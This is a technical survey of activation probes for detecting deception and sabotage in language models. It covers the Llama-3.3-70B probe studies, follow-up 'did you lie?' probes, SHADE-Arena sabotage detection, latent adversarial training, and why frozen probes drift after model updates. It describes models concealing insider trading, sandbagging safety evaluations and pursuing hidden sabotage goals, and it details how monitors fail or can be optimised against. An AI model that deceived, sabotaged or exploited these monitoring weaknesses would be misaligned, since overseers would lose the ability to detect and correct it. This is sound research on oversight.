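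*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) measured how much these choices matter by training 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of true facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The study tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, and the layer would probably have mattered more if it had included very early or late ones. Even so, a team with limited time would do better to test several instruction pairs than to search for the best layer.

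### The test on Llama-3.3-70B

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) applied logistic-regression probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct outside the question-and-answer setting. One training set used the contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive from *Representation Engineering*, and the other used responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on responses the model generated in more realistic situations, including one where it concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately performed badly on safety evaluations.

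The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. These results are strong for a weighted sum trained on such artificial data, and they are better evidence than the original LAT demonstrations, which did not include error rates.

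The errors suggest that the probe responds partly to the subject of a conversation. Its scores were far lower on ordinary chat than in the test settings, and the researchers suspected that it partly detected text related to deception, whether or not the text was deceptive. The 1% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would score honest answers in conversations where deception is plausible, which are the ones a monitor would most need to judge. Some false alarms had no obvious cause, including a high score on a plainly honest answer.

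Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the transcripts and judge whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although they had put more effort into improving the probe. In these tests, then, the activations added little to what a capable reader could get from the text. They concluded that probes are promising for future monitoring but do not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

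Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* and could match the published recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The monitor scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the chat responses' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the chat responses and used the value that 1% of the individual token scores exceeded. Correcting this lowered recall to 73.2%.

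Since the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, it must be higher than the original, which therefore flagged more than 1% of the chat responses. This can happen when high-scoring responses are short. Suppose 95 responses of 200 tokens score close to 0 throughout, and five responses of 10 tokens score about 4. The short responses contain only 0.3% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed falls among the scores of the long responses, and the monitor flags all five short ones. The AUROC figures don't depend on a threshold, so this error doesn't affect them.

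### Asking a follow-up question

A monitor does not have to look for the lie in the original response. It can add a question to the end of the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", write the answer in the model's place, and read the activations as the model processes that answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract the probe's scores:

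contrast score = score("Yes") − score("No").

If the earlier response was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the difference should be positive. If the response was honest, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, so the difference should be negative. For questions where "No" is the denial, such as whether the model did anything the user didn't ask for, the order of subtraction is reversed.

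Subtracting also removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. Suppose the probe gives a lie in a casual chat 5 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", and gives an honest answer in a conversation about fraud 6 for "Yes" and 10 for "No". On the "Yes" score alone, the honest answer looks more suspicious. The contrast scores are +4 for the lie and −4 for the honest answer, which is the right order. This addresses the problem that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found with text related to deception, but only to the extent that the subject affects both scores equally.

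Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already trained a probe on ordinary responses and found that it worked well on answers to follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues instead trained a probe on the follow-up answers. They instructed models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked each one whether it had lied. The probe was trained on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". Because a "no" could come from an honest model or a lying one, the probe could not rely on the word alone.

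They compared this probe with the original kind, which scores the response itself without a follow-up question. The models they tested had a system prompt that named the user's gender and told them to deny knowing it. The probe trained on follow-ups had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest responses left unflagged) of 0.85, while the original probe was close to chance (0.5). But on their broader test of lies told on instruction, the original probe did slightly better on the same base models, with a median of 0.85 against 0.81. Training on follow-ups therefore seems to help most with lies that look unlike the training data.

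The wording of the question has a modest effect on probe performance for most models. Across the models Cooney and colleagues tested, median balanced accuracy was 0.82 when the question was "did you lie?" and 0.79 when it asked whether the answer was honest or truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the question could change a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on their smallest model, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion parameters or more.

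The correct sign for a probe's direction isn't always obvious. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a minimal probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who asked "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activation for "No" from the one for "Yes". They set the sign from experimental results, and it is the reverse of what one would expect. Answering "Yes" to that question both refers to deception and honestly admits it, and a direction built from a single question can't separate the two.

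Since the model is already answering a question about its own honesty, there is an obvious baseline that needs no probe. After "Did you respond truthfully?", compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

self-report score = log p("No") − log p("Yes").

A high value means the model leans towards admitting a lie. If a probe does no better than this baseline, reading the activations has no advantage over asking the model. In the agentic tests described below, the best probe for each of the three largest models beat the baseline at a false-positive rate of 1%. On hidden goals and on answers changed under pressure, the baseline often matched or nearly matched the probe.

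A follow-up probe may fail because the activations lack the information or because the probe learned the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) separates these cases by training a new logistic probe on half of the follow-up activations from the test dataset and testing it on the other half. If the new probe succeeds where the original failed, the activations contained the information, and the original probe failed because of its training data.

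### Training on 163,000 transcripts

The two small training sets in the Llama study cover a narrow range of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on narrow contrasts appeared to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers, and that more varied training data reduced the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the data much more. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each covering a different topic or kind of interaction.

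About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. A typical family of transcripts starts with an honest or deceptive answer to a user and adds an honest or deceptive reply to "Did you answer accurately?", which gives four combinations. Another 18% come from families built around responses in which models lied in games, under pressure or while playing disreputable characters. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages so that a probe couldn't use either as a shortcut. Using another language model as the judge, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The collection is mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

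They trained four kinds of probe. All of them read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the last token at each layer, with the results averaged over the layers.
- The MLP probe reads the same activations but passes them through a small neural network with 256 hidden units.
- The EFC probe (early-fusion covariance) reads all the tokens of the final exchange. It joins the layers at each token, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and classifies from the averages of those numbers and the way they vary together across tokens.
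- The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers.

For the main test, the researchers used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks for AI agents. In half the runs, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden side task, such as sending money to the wrong account. A language model marked the first step where the agent worked on the side task. The researchers labeled that step and every later one as sabotage, and labeled earlier steps and all steps in honest runs as innocent. After each step, they applied the probe to the follow-up about doing anything the user had not asked for.

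The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a set of system administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but the probes need far less computation. The probes' advantage is larger at a strict threshold. With thresholds set on the test data at a false-positive rate of 1%, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3.

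The comparison was not entirely fair to the text monitors, which weren't given the system prompt with the side task, whereas the agent's activations could reflect it. However, a probe that only detected a side task in the prompt would have misclassified the innocent steps before the sabotage began, which made up about a third of all innocent steps for Qwen3.5-397B. Refusals also hurt the monitors that ran on commercial services. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to score 16% of Qwen3.5-397B's steps. Even so, a monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the sabotage steps by Kimi K3, slightly more than the best probe at 64.5%.

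Probes performed much worse on the smallest models. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best probe caught only 14% of sabotage steps at a false-positive rate of 1%. That model passed none of the main tasks, so its activations may often have held little information about what it was doing for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend for lies told on instruction. Across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all of their detectors worked better on more capable models.

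More data helped up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts, with no clear plateau, but most of the later gains were small. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.010 on Qwen3.5-397B, depending on the probe. The MLP probe on Kimi K3 was the exception, gaining 0.175. Adding more families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed made little difference. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Cooney and colleagues also saw no benefit when they retrained the probe from the Llama study on the more varied data from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

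### Larger probes against a single direction

The table compares the four designs. The weight counts and the AUROC on held-out FIBS data are for Qwen3.5-397B. For the linear and MLP probes, this AUROC is the average over single layers. Recall is the share of SHADE-Arena sabotage steps caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Trained weights | AUROC on held-out FIBS data | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Recall, Kimi K3 |
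|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24,582 | 0.925 | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| EFC | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The two probes that read many tokens are clearly better on data like the training data. The EFC probe has half as many weights as the MLP probe, so its advantage must come largely from its inputs and how it combines them. On sabotage by Kimi K3, the same two probes catch about four times as many steps as the linear probe. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the order reverses and the linear probe is the best of the four. Performance on held-out FIBS data would not have predicted this reversal, so a larger probe that does better in validation may not do better in use.

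The linear probe may also perform better with more tuning. The researchers tried four learning rates (the size of each training step), and its loss was still falling at the highest one. They acknowledge that a wider search would probably have improved both the linear and the MLP probes. However, Cooney and colleagues searched extensively for a good single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, a recent large model, varying the data, the classifier and its settings, and their best balanced accuracy was 0.91. This suggests that there is a limit to how accurate a probe can be when it reads only one layer.

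A single direction is easy to check. It is one vector per layer, so a researcher can add it to the activations or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Two teams can measure the angle between their vectors. Because the score is a plain sum, researchers can also see how much each token of a response contributed to the average. The axial probe has no such vector, and its score depends on how millions of weights combine information from different tokens and layers. Finding out what it has learned is a separate research problem.

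Once the activations are recorded, calculating the difference of means takes almost no compute, and fitting a logistic regression to the same data takes little more. A team can fit both first and use them as baselines for anything larger. The results on Nemotron-3 Ultra show why the team should make this comparison on the target model itself, with kinds of deception absent from the training data and at the false-positive rate the monitor must meet.

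## Latent adversarial training and its effect on a probe

Because latent adversarial training changes the target model's weights, it may also change the activations that an existing probe reads.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a network fail, then trains the network on them. With images, the search can follow gradients, adjusting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so researchers can't use gradients on it directly, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. Activations are continuous, so the same kind of search is possible inside a language model.

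Latent adversarial training began with image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* found that small changes to the middle layers could still fool networks that had learned to resist altered images. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, two passes of latent adversarial training brought accuracy on attacked images to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after two more passes of ordinary adversarial training. Adding random noise to the same layer gave 47.0%, so the gain came from searching for harmful changes rather than from simply disturbing the layer.

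### The inner search and the outer update

Split the model into two parts. The first, f_θ, turns a text x into activations at some layer, and the second, g_θ, turns those activations into an output. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, y_i for the desired response to example i, and L for the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give that response. The objective that Sheshadri and colleagues use is

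min_θ Σ_i L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), y_i),

where δ_i is a change to the activations for example i. An inner search chooses δ_i. In the untargeted form, it looks for the change that moves the model furthest from the desired response:

δ_i = argmax L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ), y_i), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The targeted form needs an example ỹ_i of the bad behaviour, and looks for the change that makes it most likely:

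δ_i = argmin L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ), ỹ_i), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes this structure as a bi-level optimisation. The inner loop usually runs projected gradient descent, which takes a small step along the gradient, scales δ back to length ε if it is longer, and repeats. The outer loop then updates the weights with δ in place, and the inner loop starts again on the changed model. Without the limit ε, the inner loop could always succeed by overwriting the activations, and the model would learn nothing useful.

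To make models refuse harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues paired each request with a refusal and a harmful answer. The inner search changed activations to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the outer update trained the model to do the opposite. The search changed activations only at the prompt's tokens, in four layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they also trained the model on harmless conversations without perturbations. In some experiments, this training penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's.

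One experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared refusal training alone with refusal training that also perturbed the token embeddings and hidden layers. Adding the perturbations lowered the success rate of attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request from 14.3% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers, because the embeddings were perturbed too. Untargeted training did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against two, though it reduced general performance less.

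A model that behaves well after this training may still contain whatever produced its bad behaviour. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. The retraining closed 59.9% of the performance gap to the original model, compared with 74.7% for models that had unlearned without latent perturbations. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found the method sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

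*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a full configuration for targeted latent adversarial training, which served as a baseline on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Where the search changes activations | Embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Limit on the change | Euclidean length 6.0 |
| Inner search | 16 steps of projected gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 |
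| Outer update | 4 gradient steps per round, learning rate 0.00008 |
| Weights trained | Rank-64 LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the frozen weights) |
| Total training | 500 steps |

A limit of 6.0 is not comparable across models, because the typical length of an activation differs between models and layers. On three of the four models, latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety than Assogba and colleagues' method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods reached comparable safety, but latent adversarial training reduced the model's general ability markedly more. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the technique for a purpose other than refusals, to stop models from repeating private details in their input.

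### What happened to the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one further trained against perturbed embeddings, and one further trained against perturbations at the fourth layer. For each version, they recorded the last-token activation at layer 14 for 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They took the difference between the mean activations of the two groups as that version's refusal direction.

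They also paired the instructions and applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the differences. In the original model, the first component explained 49% of the variance and the second about 5%. After latent adversarial training, the first explained 54% and the second 20%. Training on perturbed embeddings did not raise either share, and the components explained 44% and 5%.

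The paper describes the representation after latent adversarial training as more concentrated, because the top two components now explain about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% before. A summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describes it as more distributed. That also fits the numbers, since the second component grew from a tenth of the size of the first to more than a third. The second description matters more for a probe with a single direction, because the first component's share of the variance explained by the top two fell from 91% to 73%.

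Abbas and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from the activations at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. A low count means the direction was important for refusing.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Direction from latent adversarial training removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
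| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained on perturbed hidden layer | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The paper concludes that latent adversarial training left the model more vulnerable than the original to the removal of its own direction. The evidence for that is weak, because removing each model's own direction left 16.9% of refusals in the retrained model and 20.4% in the original, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the old and new directions is clearer. In the retrained model, removing the old direction left 25.8% of refusals and removing the new one left 16.9%, so the old direction was no longer the best available for suppressing refusals.

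The new direction was also more effective than the old one on the original model, so it may be a cleaner estimate of something both models share. The result therefore doesn't establish that refusal moved to a different direction. The experiment also measures how a direction affects behaviour, not how well it detects anything, and it covers only one small model from 2023 and one perturbed layer.

### Testing the probe again

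A probe's weights w stay fixed when the target model is retrained, so if the activation for some text changes from h to h′, the probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h). The training objective doesn't keep this change small, because both the main loss and the KL penalty are computed from the model's output. The activations at the probe's layer can therefore change a lot as long as later layers compensate.

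Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), and honest and deceptive responses have average activations of (−2, 0) and (2, 0). If training rotates both averages by 60 degrees, to about (−1, −1.7) and (1, 1.7), they stay equally far apart, but the gap between their probe scores falls from 4 to 2. If the spread of scores within each class stays the same, the probe will make more errors. A new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would restore the full gap.

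A probe's scores on a fixed text are certain to stay the same after latent adversarial training only if the probe reads a layer before every weight the training changes. This is possible when training updates only some layers, as in one of Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning methods, which updated only three. Even then, the retrained model writes different responses, so the probe's error rates may still change.

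No published study appears to have tested a deception probe before and after latent adversarial training. The nearest evidence comes from the refusal study and work on ordinary fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen probes lose accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and that retrained ones recover most of it. Latent adversarial training could raise or lower a deception probe's accuracy, since it might make the difference between honest and deceptive activations larger or smaller.

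In the missing experiment, researchers would collect new honest and deceptive responses from the retrained model, score them with both the old probe and a new one fitted to the retrained model's activations, and compare the results. If only the old probe does badly, the direction has moved and refitting is enough. If both do badly, the signal may have become weaker or harder to read with a weighted sum.

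### Training the probe against bounded changes

The phrase "latent adversarial training probe" could also describe a probe that is itself trained with latent adversarial training. In that case, the target model stays fixed, the inner search changes the recorded activation, and the outer update adjusts the probe's weights. For a linear probe, the inner search has an exact solution.

With labels y = ±1 as before (+1 for deceptive), the logistic loss after a change δ to the activation h is

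log(1 + exp(−y(w·(h + δ) + b))).

The loss rises as y(w·(h + δ) + b) falls, and only the term y(w·δ) depends on δ, so the worst change is the one that makes this term as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't be less than minus the product of the two lengths, so

y(w·δ) ≥ −‖w‖‖δ‖ ≥ −ε‖w‖.

The change δ = −εy w/‖w‖ reaches this limit. It has length ε and points straight towards the wrong side of the probe's boundary. Substituting it gives the worst-case loss:

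log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + ε‖w‖)).

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives the same result for other ways of measuring δ, using Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz.

If a deceptive example has h = (1, 1) and a probe has w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = 0.2, then the length of w is 2 and the score is 3. With ε = 0.5, the worst change to h is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the score to 2.

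| ε | Worst-case score | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 |

The score reaches zero at ε = 1.5, the distance from the activation to the boundary (3/‖w‖). Doubling w and b doubles the score but leaves this distance unchanged, so large scores alone don't make a probe robust. If a monitor averages scores over many tokens and each token's activation changes by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε‖w‖.

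The term ε‖w‖ discourages large weights, much like the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² in ordinary logistic regression. But because it is inside the loss function, it has little effect on examples far from the boundary, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed for a related bound. With ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, the term adds 0.08 to the loss of an example with a score of 3, and less than 0.0001 to that of an example with a score of 10.

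The formula also limits how large ε can usefully be. With equal numbers of each class, the best weights are exactly zero once ε reaches half the distance between the class means, because changes of that size could move both means to the same point. Just below this value, the weights are small and point in almost the same direction as the difference between the class means.

In the earlier example with response length, ordinary logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference of means. Training with ε up to about 0.7 gives the same direction. The angle falls to 17 degrees at ε = 0.8 and 7 degrees at 0.9, and the weights become zero at 1. In the new setting, where length affects only the second entry, the direction for ε = 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.75 for ordinary logistic regression. On the training data, the direction for ε = 0.8 has an AUROC of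 0.75 and ordinary logistic regression has 1. The change of setting moved every activation by 2, which is more than the bound ε covered. The probe did better in the new setting because favouring smaller weights happened to give a better direction.

### What the bound leaves uncovered

The guarantee applies only to changes of length ε or less at the layer the probe reads. A Euclidean limit treats all directions alike, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore call such a limit "arguably unnatural" for activations. In one unlearning experiment, they rescaled the limit to match this variation, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. For a probe, the worst change points along w, but ordinary text may rarely move activations in that direction, or may move them much further than ε.

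The extra term also depends on how the size of a change is measured. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) restates that if each entry can change by at most c, the term becomes c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a probe with 4,096 weights of equal size, this sum is 64 times the Euclidean length ‖w‖. Changing every entry by 0.01 can therefore shift the score by 0.64‖w‖, more than the 0.5‖w‖ that a Euclidean limit of 0.5 allows.

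A small change to the text can cause a large change in the activations at the probe's layer. A change of writing style can make a probe trained on narrow data fail, although *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles after training on more varied ones. Probes can also fail when something is optimised against them, so accuracy on ordinary data is not evidence of robustness.

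The bound also doesn't cover wrong labels. If the training data label honest mistakes as lies, training on the worst-case loss produces a probe that detects mistakes more robustly. Updates to the target model's weights are outside the bound too, because they can move the activations by more than ε even when the text stays the same.

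## Why a probe is tied to one version of one model

Each of a probe's weights multiplies the activation entry at the same position, but nothing in a model's training gives those positions a fixed meaning. Suppose we swap the first two entries of every vector in a model's residual stream and reorder its weight matrices to match. The model still gives the same output for every input, but the probe's first two weights now multiply the wrong entries. Two separately trained models start from different random weights, so there is no reason for their entries to correspond, even if the models have similar abilities.

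Activation vectors from different models often differ in length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, studied models whose activation vectors ranged from 2,048 to 4,096 entries. A probe with 2,048 weights can't score a vector with 4,096 entries. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, so Bakker and Louizos could apply a probe for unsafe answers from one model directly to the other. Across two datasets and transfer in both directions, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, which is about chance. Probes tested on the model they came from averaged 0.97 and 0.89 on the same datasets.

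Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same coordinates, so a direction from one is more likely to work on another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues' directions for detecting "sleeper agents" (models that misbehave only after a trigger) worked across models with different hidden goals and the same base, but not across different bases.

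### A rotation in two dimensions

Fine-tuning can still move the coordinates of a single model. Suppose deception changes the first entry of an activation from −2 to 2, while the topic of the conversation sets the second entry to 4 or −4. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 ignores the topic and makes no errors. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation by 30 degrees:

h′ = (h₁ cos 30° − h₂ sin 30°, h₁ sin 30° + h₂ cos 30°).

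The table compares the old probe with one refitted to the new activations, which has weights (0.87, 0.5).

| Response | Old activation | Old probe, before | New activation | Old probe, after | Refitted probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, topic A | (−2, 4) | −2 | (−3.7, 2.5) | −3.7 | −2 |
| Honest, topic B | (−2, −4) | −2 | (0.3, −4.5) | 0.3 | −2 |
| Deceptive, topic A | (2, 4) | 2 | (−0.3, 4.5) | −0.3 | 2 |
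| Deceptive, topic B | (2, −4) | 2 | (3.7, −2.5) | 3.7 | 2 |

The old probe now flags one honest response and misses one deceptive response, and its AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.75. If the rotation were 90 degrees, the old probe would measure only the topic, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The refitted probe works as well as the old one did before the rotation, because the rotation moved the information without destroying any of it.

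Most of the loss in accuracy comes from variation in topic. If the topic changed the second entry only between −1 and 1, the old probe would still separate the classes perfectly after any rotation of less than 63 degrees. The loss therefore depends on both the angle and how much activations vary along the direction that the rotation turns toward the probe's direction.

This may explain why some probes still work after large rotations. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. In the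 distilled models, the old probes should have kept 82–86% of the available separation between the classes based on rotation alone, but they kept 88–98%.

Training also does more than rotate a model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that, in experiments with small models, probes for the content of a text fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Undoing the best-fitting rotation corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations in some directions.

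### Frozen probes after routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, by Evan Duan, is the most systematic test of how often routine updates make a probe stale. It covers two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe:

- harmfulness, which detects harmful requests;
- privacy, which detects personal information such as names and addresses;
- refusal-compliance, which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe;
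- high stakes, which separates serious situations from trivial ones in artificial prompts built from templates.

Duan trained logistic-regression probes at six layers of each original model, using five random subsets of the training data, and then froze them. The probes read the last token of the prompt. He used the frozen probes to score the same test prompts on updated versions of each model, covering 12 kinds of update. Three kinds of quantization were unavailable for Gemma, so there were 2,520 test cells, each combining one model, probe type, update, layer and training subset.

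Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. LoRA fine-tuning trains only small added matrices, which a developer can later merge into the weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of matrices on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
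| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The effects of quantization and fine-tuning differ greatly in both models. Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging the LoRA matrices made almost no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the software applies it. The gap between 43% for LoRA and 54% for QLoRA may partly reflect the training data, because the QLoRA figure comes only from fine-tuning on safety data, while the LoRA figures also include fine-tuning on privacy data and general instructions.

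The 2,520 cells are also much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be, because they reuse two models and four datasets, and neighbouring layers or overlapping training subsets tend to succeed and fail together. The percentages describe these tests well but are not reliable estimates for other models.

The next table gives the results by type of probe. The changes are medians over all updates, including quantization.

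| Probe | Original AUROC | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

For harmfulness, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC and 0.10 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe that had caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts would catch 70 after such a loss in recall. A team that looked only at AUROC could easily dismiss the change as small. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two false alarms.

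The ranking of the four probes may not hold in other settings. Duan found the refusal-compliance probe the most stable, using prompts from a collection called XSTest. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on XSTest and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the 3-billion-parameter model.

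Duan also trained predictors to identify which probes would go stale, using information available before the update. The predictors ranked the risk better than simple averages did for updates and kinds of probe left out of their training, but had no clear advantage on a language model left out of it. A team with many probes could use such predictions to decide which to test first.

None of the four probes is a deception probe, and neither model has more than 7 billion parameters. All four probes classify prompts, while a deception probe usually reads the model's response. In an additional test of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts. Deception probes could therefore be more fragile than the main results suggest, but 12 cells are too few to establish this.

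A model update can change a probe's false-positive rate even when its AUROC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze a probe for harmful prompts and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then tested 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in these comparisons, so none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. A team that keeps its probe after an update still has to estimate the threshold again.

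### Refitting and realignment

Refitting a stale probe to labelled activations from the updated model usually restores most of the lost performance. In 42 cells that Duan checked, refitting recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. If an update had lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a recovery of that size would bring it back to about 0.948. The updated models therefore still contained nearly all the information the probes needed, but the stale probes were reading the wrong direction.

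There is also a way to repair a probe without labels. The researcher runs the same texts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations h_i and h′_i, and then looks for a matrix A and a vector c that turn the new activations back into the old ones. A simple version minimises

Σ_i ‖A h′_i + c − h_i‖².

The old probe then scores the converted activation:

score = w·(A h′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + w·c + b.

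The right-hand side is another linear probe, with new weights Aᵀw and a new constant. In the two-dimensional example, A rotates the activations back by 30 degrees, so Aᵀw is (0.87, 0.5), the same weights as the refitted probe.

Duan tried this realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the repaired probes did much better than that. The best reached 0.853 to 0.861 for privacy, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmfulness, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the gains depended on matching each text's activations across the two models.

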